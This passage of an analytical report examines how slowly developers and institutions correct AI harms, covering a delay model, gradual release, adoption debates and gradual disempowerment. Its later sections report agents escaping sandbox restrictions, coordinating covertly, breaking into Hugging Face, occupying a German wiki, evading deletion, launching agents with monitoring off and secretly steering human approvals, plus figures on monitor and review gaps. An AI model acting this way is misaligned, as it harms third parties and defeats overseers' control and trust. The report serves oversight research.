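The system can tolerate the longest delay when the correction is only slightly stronger than the growth, but no value of *k* keeps it in check if the delay τ is 1/*a* or more. Something that grows at rate *a* doubles every 0.69/*a*, so the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. An uncorrected fault grows to 2.7 times its original size in that time.

For a fault that doubles every four months, the limit is 4 × 1.44, or about 5.8 months.

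| Delay | Size of an uncorrected fault after the delay | Corrections that work, as multiples of the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.02 times the original | Between 1 and about 91 |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | Between 1 and about 8.4 |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | Between 1 and about 2.4 |
| 5 months | 2.4 times | Between 1 and about 1.2 |
| 11 months | 6.7 times | None |

OpenAI took about three days to edit ChatGPT's prompt in April 2025, and Ofcom has been investigating X for almost eleven months. With a three-day delay, a developer can badly misjudge how strong the correction should be and still keep the system in check. With a five-month delay there is almost no room for error, and with an eleven-month delay no correction of this kind can work.

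This is an illustration, not a forecast for ChatGPT or Grok. The four-month figure is an assumption loosely based on the growth of AI capabilities. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the length of tasks leading models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The trend depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes, and growth appears to have been faster since 2024. A seven-month doubling time would raise the limit to about 10 months, still less than 11.

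Doubling a capability does not double the harm. For example, a model that can complete tasks twice as long does not flatter people twice as much. Many faults don't grow on their own, and a late correction can still remove them, although more people will have encountered them by then.

The equation also overstates the risk of drastic measures. In the equation, an overshoot grows like the original fault, but a chatbot that has become too cold does not keep getting colder. A developer can also stop new output, even after a long delay, by switching the system off, as Microsoft did with Tay, instead of adjusting it in proportion to an old measurement.

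However, the equation sets too loose a standard for irreversible harm, because it assumes that a fault of any size can be reversed. Suppose the harm becomes permanent once the fault has doubled, perhaps because copies of a dangerous model have spread too widely to recall. If the fault doubles every four months, a correction after five months comes too late, even though the table lists some corrections with that delay as working. Similarly, no later correction can undo a suicide to which a chatbot contributed.

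Kunisch and Rodrigues also describe a way to overcome the delay, in which the controller forecasts how large the fault will be when the correction takes effect and responds to that instead of the fault's old size. The method requires a good estimate of the present situation and a reliable rule for how it will change. Developers have neither for most complaints about chatbots, but they can test for a known fault before releasing the next model, which removes some of the delay.

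### Why corrections come late

The equations keep the delay and the strength of the correction fixed, but both can get worse as a technology spreads. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could change it cheaply but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. GPT-4o became hard to remove in little more than a year because many users had come to depend on it.

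Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this dilemma. He recommended making decisions that people can correct later and choosing technologies whose mistakes do little damage. For an AI developer, this favors keeping an earlier version of a model ready for a rollback. It also counts against publishing the parameters of a model that might prove dangerous, because the developer cannot take them back.

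Legal scholars call a related difficulty the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), the law professor Gary Marchant argued that technology was accelerating while the law, if anything, was slowing down. Legislatures deadlock, agencies follow lengthy procedures, and court cases take years. The EU's ban on AI nudification, for example, took effect eleven months after Grok's surge of sexualized images. Laws also tend to fit the technology that existed when legislators wrote them.

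Similarly, *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) argues that AI can enter people's work faster than companies and other organizations can revise their rules for that work.

The law does not always lag behind technology. Megan Garcia could sue Character.AI without waiting for a statute on companion chatbots. In some fields, a regulator must approve a technology before it is used, as with medical devices in hospitals. Regulators can also require an automatic stop. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules provided for pauses in trading.

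In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of broken parts. Popchanovska and colleagues summarize her theory as a hierarchy in which regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operations, and operators constrain the technical process. Each level gives instructions to the one below and receives information back. Accidents happen when a safety rule is missing or unenforced, or when the returning information is missing, wrong or late.

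Several failures in the earlier cases fit this description, and faster feedback would not have prevented all of them. OpenAI received thumbs-up ratings immediately, but they were a poor way to detect flattery. According to his parents' lawsuit, Adam Raine's messages were flagged, but the flags led to no help. Popchanovska and colleagues add that when a company denies a problem, it withholds information that regulators and courts need, which can prolong the harm.

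Late information is most harmful where events follow one another quickly. Popchanovska and colleagues apply the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI systems whose output feeds into other automated steps. A wrong answer can lead to a decision that is hard to reverse before anyone has seen the answer.

### Releasing systems in small steps

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that it could learn about such problems by releasing successively stronger systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Gradual release would also give people, institutions and policymakers time to adapt and to write regulations while the stakes are fairly low. The company wanted "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", partly to avoid having only one chance to get things right.

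OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this policy on the belief that AI improves continuously, so each system provides lessons for making the next one safe. If a single release brought a huge jump, developers would have no comparable earlier system to learn from.

The flattery episode of April 2025 partly supports the policy, because users quickly found a fault that OpenAI had missed. But even a small step in capability can reach a very large number of people, so the public was already exposed to the fault while giving feedback.

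Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, said in Fortune (2025) that gradual release works best when a developer releases models frequently, with only minor changes between them. That may not be practical for OpenAI, because some of its systems could differ significantly from anything it has released before. The company might then learn little about a new system from feedback on the old one, even if that feedback was fast and accurate.

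The same article reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of rewriting its safety history. OpenAI had attributed its initial refusal to release its 2019 model GPT-2 to the belief in sudden jumps. Brundage saw GPT-2 as an early example of gradual release, because OpenAI published larger versions in stages and shared what it learned at each one. On that view, gradual release includes waiting to see what happens before taking the next step.

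OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It says it may limit riskier systems to trusted users or controlled settings, or release only the tools that an AI has developed, not the AI itself. These limits would reduce exposure but leave fewer outsiders able to find faults. A company that restricts a system this way needs independent testers to replace some of the public feedback it gives up.

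### Whether slow adoption leaves enough time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will have more time than the pace of AI research suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and from people adopting those products. They locate the benefits and risks mainly in deployment, which depends on how fast people and organizations can change. The harm's growth rate in the second equation can therefore be low even when test scores rise rapidly.

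They give the historical example of electricity, which brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work. A study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm, as in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that was supposed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors having already made the diagnosis it was meant to provide.

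AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may hesitate to buy a sepsis detector, but the article cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any institution arranging it. It also points to the untested Grok update of July 2025, after which millions of people kept consulting the chatbot. AI companies face few barriers to using their own latest models, so the group expects adoption to be fastest there and AI that speeds up AI research to follow.

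A hospital that buys an AI tool can record its errors and complain to the supplier. If doctors consult a chatbot informally, the hospital may not know that AI contributed to a mistake, so errors take longer to detect just as adoption speeds up.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, described some points on which the two camps agreed. Both expected AI to behave like a normal technology until it could do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. If such a system were built and deployed within a decade, they agreed, the normal-technology view would have failed. They also agreed that secret, rapid progress would be dangerous, and that the public should quickly receive information about capabilities and safety incidents. The statement described AI before that point as mostly a tool that could not work alone for long,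 which fits the agents in use by late 2026 less well.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more emphasis on the conditions of their argument. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with past trends, such as self-improving AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organizational change to set the pace. But they say that institutions need serious reforms and call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. In this version of the argument, institutions have to use the time that slow adoption gives them.

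Slow adoption of AI gives society more time to deal with lost jobs or automated hospitals than with the faults of products already in wide use. Everyday experience gives the slow view some support. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) wrote in September that AI was still "a rounding error in everyday life" and that the transformation could take a century. But a chatbot can harm someone without transforming an industry. A lonely teenager needs only a phone and an account to use one, and OpenAI can update its chatbot for hundreds of millions of people over a weekend.

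### Preparing society as well as correcting the model

Some harm will occur however well developers respond, so society can also try to make each failure less damaging. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues recommend a repeating cycle in which institutions identify and forecast risks, work out possible responses, carry out the suitable ones, and measure their effects. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can do this effectively. They also recommend using AI to strengthen defenses against cyberattacks.

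Safeguards outside the model have an advantage when its developer is slow to respond or has lost control of it. A bank that confirms large transfers through a second channel is safer from fraud that uses AI-generated voices, whichever company's software produced them. Nobody has to identify the developer or persuade it to issue an update.

But adaptation is also a form of delayed correction. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that the cycle is especially hard for AI, because the technology changes quickly, its effects could be very large, and the path from use to harm is sometimes indirect. If the danger changes faster than institutions can complete each round, they will keep preparing for an outdated version of it. As in control engineering, sufficiently accurate forecasts can make up for some of the delay.

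It is also hard to know whether a society has become more resilient. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) builds on this work by proposing ways to measure the capacities that help a society cope with shocks from AI, though it acknowledges that the concept of societal resilience is controversial. If a government doesn't measure these capacities, it can announce training programs and emergency plans without learning whether they help it respond faster, much as a developer can announce a safeguard that no outsider has tested.

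### If people lose the power to object

The corrections discussed so far arrive too late. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how they might also become too weak. Governments need citizens' taxes and labor, and companies need workers and customers. This dependence gives people influence even when no law does. If AI takes over the work and much of the participation, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

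Human influence over the economy and the state could slowly erode as individual employers and agencies adopt AI for ordinary reasons, such as cost. The process requires no AI rebellion or sudden advance in capabilities. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could end in an existential catastrophe, and that preventing this would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new basic research.

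In the second equation, *k* would then fall over time. Once the correction is weaker than the growth of the problem, the problem grows even if the delay is zero. Faster complaint forms and updates would not help people whose objections no longer had any influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the scenario for assuming, as similar accounts do, that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who are losing their jobs could slow the technology by striking, voting for restrictions or refusing to buy AI products while they still have some leverage. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control and to spend a growing share of their work directing and supervising AI.

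These replies are most convincing when losses are sudden and easy to see. People are less likely to resist a long series of small changes that each save them time or money, and by the time they object together, they may have less bargaining power. But late resistance may still succeed, and Kulveit and colleagues' scenario depends on institutions weakening in several areas at once.

OpenAI gave way to protests about GPT-4o in 2025 but not in 2026, when the model had few users left. This small comparison suggests that a company can hear an objection promptly and still ignore it once it no longer needs the people objecting. It is not an example of gradual disempowerment, because those users had not lost their jobs to AI.

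## AI agents: faster action and less public view

People can object only to behavior they know about, and AI agents often act where nobody outside the developer can see them. An agent carries out many steps, such as writing code, running it and contacting other computers, with little or no human approval of each one. A chatbot's bad advice does harm after someone reads and follows it, so at least one person can complain, whereas an agent can break into a computer system without anyone reading its output first. The victims may not notice until the harm is done, and they may find no evidence that an AI was involved.

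Agents also do much of their work inside the companies that build them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a November report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, collects what those companies have disclosed. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. It estimated that AI led 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The public doesn't interact with these agents and has no thumbs-down button to rate them.

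### From the first flag to the end of the run

OpenAI has published a timeline of how one of its internal agents got around restrictions on its internet access and reached a chatbot outside the company. Pistillo and colleagues quote the intervals between events, which show how fast a developer can react without any public complaint.

| Step | Time taken | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior to automated flag | Up to 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
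| Flag to start of human review | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Start of review to end of the run | 2.5 hours | 2 hours 48 minutes |

That is about as fast as the quickest chatbot corrections, such as xAI's restoration of Grok's prompt in May 2025. But almost nine-tenths of the delay came after human review began. A reviewer may need time to rule out a false alarm, and stopping a long run loses its work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announced a rule that staff should pause activity that sets off the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The agent ran for five times that long after review began, but the run may have predated the rule, or the alert may not have been severe enough for the rule to apply.

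An agent can do a lot in 2.5 hours. In a separate case, a model took an hour to find a weakness in its restrictions so that it could post its results on a public website. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking individual actions is no longer enough for models that work for hours, days or weeks, because each step can look harmless even when the whole sequence does not.

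### How much agent activity people review

Within minutes, a human was reviewing the agent that had reached the outside chatbot, but people review very little agent activity. OpenAI's figures imply that its system escalated for review between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 records of its internal coding agents' work. For Anthropic, Pistillo and colleagues could estimate what share of all activity, and of flagged activity, people review.

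| Anthropic's most-used internal platform, per week | Records | Share of all activity | Share of flagged activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agent activity | 50 to 100 million | 100% | |
| Flagged by automated monitors | About 100,000 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 100% |
| Reviewed by people | About 50 | 0.00005% to 0.0001% | 0.05% |

People at Anthropic therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged records, and at most about one in a million of all records. Automated filters and AI-written summaries select the 50 they read, and most flags may be trivial or mistaken. But Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or the human review, so the figures can't show how many serious cases the filters discard.

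Anthropic says people almost always complete these reviews within a week of the activity, and within a few days when a model is new. That schedule suits an audit better than an emergency. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and people still reviewed 50 a week, reading them all would take almost two years. Staff would surely work faster in a crisis, but a small team couldn't quickly grow to a hundred times its size.

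The companies have a reason to review less, because every human check slows the work. Anthropic reports that sessions with Claude spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Human approval can also be a weak safeguard. In a trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, 86% of the time people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favor.

Monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic's figures cover only one platform, OpenAI says it monitors models in "most" settings, and OpenAI's agents have sometimes launched other agents with monitoring switched off.

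### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. They found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages on an unauthorized message board, then searched other companies' computers for answers to their test questions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

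| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message during training |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident after an internal service fails |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service; agents regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
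| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account and lists its changes |

OpenAI made a change three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, the first public report. That interval does not show how OpenAI responds to objections, because an internal alert prompted the change and the company did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until the following day. Criticism of OpenAI could begin only after the company's own disclosure. Komaitis (2026) responded in *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment* one day after that disclosure and 11 days after the break-in.

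About seven weeks passed between the OpenAI team's observation in late May and the first stopped tests. OpenAI says the managers who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They erased it during their repairs without realizing what it was, and the agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. The problem returned within three days of the security team's first steps, much faster than chatbot faults that come back with the next model.

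OpenAI already had software that could have caught the agents. It monitors the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and some agents had written that the intrusion was unauthorized or unethical. The main failure was that OpenAI was not running this software on these tests. The company later estimated, with the benefit of hindsight, that the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in and more than a week before the actual alert.

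OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the attack, and had deliberately left off many of the protections it gives customers. When it later repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, attempts to compromise its systems fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. A company's public products may therefore behave much better than the agents it runs privately. Pistillo and colleagues list other incidents in 2026 involving Anthropic, Google and Meta, and say all of them began in internal use.

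### Thousands of messages on a German wiki

OpenAI agents had also been using DseWiki, a German programming site whose owner had no connection to the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports more than 15,000 edits to the site in May and June. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the total at 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names the agents had given themselves. The agents shared test answers and discussed ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

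The wiki's administrator was deleting the pages by 19 June, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. The date comes from a message in which an agent wrote that the deletions were in alphabetical order. One agent created a backup page beginning with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. The deletions were a kind of objection, but they cleaned up one site without giving OpenAI's staff any reason to act.

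Outside researchers found the messages in late August and published their findings on 4 September, more than three months after the agents' first edits. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* that OpenAI told reporters that day it was investigating. OpenAI soon acknowledged that the agents were its own. Stan (2026) reports in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that two researchers had found the edits by searching the open web, and that OpenAI already knew about the incident. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks.

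Response latency makes little sense as a measure here because the changes most likely to prevent a repeat, such as tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of training, came in July and August, before the researchers published anything. OpenAI made them because Hugging Face, a larger victim, had noticed the damage and announced it. The administrator of a small wiki benefited from the changes but did not cause them.

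### Corrections prepared in advance

When an agent can do serious damage within hours, its developer has little time to debate what to do. To address this problem, O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers plan "deployment corrections" in advance, deciding which events would trigger a restriction, who could order it and what customers would use in the meantime. The restrictions range from blocking individual users to shutting the model down, and include limits on how often or for what purpose people may use it. For agents, a developer could cut off particular tools or prevent a model from setting itself new goals.

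The plan has four stages: preparation, monitoring, carrying out the correction, and recovery. An invented scenario illustrates them. A company raises the number of requests customers may send per hour, which makes agents built on its model far more useful. Journalists then discover that someone is using such agents to destabilize a small country. The company's security team has planned for this kind of misuse and restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts that limit several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding safeguards.

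O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers where a failure could unfold quickly, and human decisions where a case needs careful thought or the automatic system has missed something. Nuclear plants already use emergency stops. A badly chosen trigger can interrupt customers' work with false alarms, or miss a failure and let the harm continue. A company that often stops its model may also lose business to a less careful competitor.

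Several of the measures OpenAI announced in August 2026 resemble the proposal, although it was mainly about models already on sale and the Hugging Face agents were still in testing.

| Part of the 2023 proposal | OpenAI's measures in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Thresholds set in advance | Automatic alerts to staff, with the 30-minute rule for severe cases |
| Clear authority | Rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it |
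| Limits on tools and access | Stronger isolation and less internet access |
| Continuous monitoring | Required for training and tests in which powerful models use tools |
| Shutdown | A temporary pause in some training; automatic shutdown as a long-term goal |

OpenAI may have taken these measures from ordinary computer security, which also inspired O'Brien and colleagues. The list sensibly omits rollback. Restoring an earlier model stopped much of GPT-4o's flattery, but it cannot undo a break-in or make copied data private again.

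Other companies have adopted parts of the approach. Anthropic and OpenAI offer automated reviewers that can block an agent's risky actions, although Pistillo and colleagues note that a blocked agent may keep looking for another way. Anthropic is also considering which research decisions should always require human approval, but has not named them.

The evidence that these measures work is still limited. Apollo has tested both companies' automated reviewers by planting faults in records of real agent work. No company has published a similar test of the people who are supposed to respond, even though they accounted for most of the delay in OpenAI's timed case.

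### Models that nobody can recall

O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with public weights (parameters) from their proposal, because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" once people have their own copies. People can also remove the safeguards from a copy and pass it on, and the same is true of stolen weights.

OpenAI could quarantine the model behind the Hugging Face attack because it still controlled the weights. The company expects many models from other developers, including openly available ones, to have similar abilities soon. If an attacking agent ran on a private copy of an openly available model, no developer would receive an alert and no company could stop all the copies, so the victim would have to rely on its own security.

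When one model's weights become public, companies may also have to change models whose weights stay private. In another invented scenario from the 2023 proposal, a powerful model leaks, and its users develop attacks that defeat the filters on a competitor's stronger model. The competitor has to withdraw that model until it can withstand the attacks. The useful time to object to releasing dangerous weights is therefore before the release, when the public has the least experience with the model.

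However, open release lets outside researchers examine a model without asking the developer's permission, and they may find faults that a company with a closed model would miss or conceal. They can warn others about those faults, but they can't ensure that everyone running a copy installs a fix.

### Warnings from insiders and evaluators

If the public cannot see a company's internal agents, employees and invited evaluators have to notice some of the problems that the public otherwise would. Employees can warn earliest, as the OpenAI team could have done in late May, but a warning helps only if it reaches someone with the authority to stop the run. Evaluators usually arrive later and can examine only what the company lets them see.

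OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, unusually broad access to data about the Hugging Face attack, and METR said this greatly strengthened its report. A few weeks earlier, METR had outlined which questions such investigations should answer, what access investigators might need and how they should share their findings.

Other investigations have been more restricted. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues call this the most extensive independent assessment so far, but report that most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was also dropped.

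The position of insiders became a subject of public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

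Korbak said OpenAI verbally attributed the dismissal to how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang was told the reason was opening an executive's email, but said the company had granted that access for recruiting and had not acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its newest model, and warned that the company might use their dismissal to justify giving outside evaluators less access.

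OpenAI replied the next morning that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

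The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not described the violations in detail, and the accounts of what managers told the researchers come from the researchers themselves. A company that gives staff access to dangerous models and private email needs enforceable rules about both. But even if all three dismissals were justified, employees who do not know what contact with an evaluator is allowed may avoid it, which would delay the next warning.

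### Whether automated monitoring answers to the public

Supporters of automated monitoring can point out that it is much faster than public scrutiny. OpenAI's monitor flagged one agent within 15 minutes, while Hugging Face took five days to announce the break-in and outside researchers took months to find the wiki messages. Software that blocks an action before it happens can be faster still. Because agents can gain new access overnight, delays that would be acceptable for a slowly growing fault are far too long for them, and public protest cannot be the main way to stop them.

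A fast monitor also helps people who have never heard of it. The wiki's administrator did not want the agents there, and OpenAI had not meant them to be online. A monitor that enforced OpenAI's own rules would have protected the administrator better than a complaint form.

The interests of a company and the public do not always coincide. OpenAI's release checks in April 2025 did not test for flattery, and a monitor enforcing X's rules as they stood before January 2026 might have approved many of the pictures in which Grok undressed people. A monitor detects only what someone has set it to detect. Usually the developer makes that choice, and the people affected have no say in it.

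Fast detection does not guarantee disclosure either. If a monitor had caught the wiki messages on the first day, OpenAI could still have waited until September to mention them. A government can force a company to withdraw a model, as the United States did with Anthropic's in June 2026, but it first has to know something is wrong. Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would give cabinet members emergency powers over dangerous AI, but those officials would need reliable reports from inside the companies to know when to use them.

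Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how long they take to flag, review and stop harmful agent activity. They also want companies to measure how many planted faults get past both monitors and human reviewers. American airport security tests its screeners similarly, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays to see how many they catch. Such tests probably make detection look better than it is, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

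The proposal would let companies report confidentially to the government, publish the information, or both. Confidential reports could help officials intervene in time and would reveal less to attackers. But someone like the wiki's administrator would learn nothing from them, so for public accountability, the companies or the government would have to publish at least the response times and the share of planted faults that got through.
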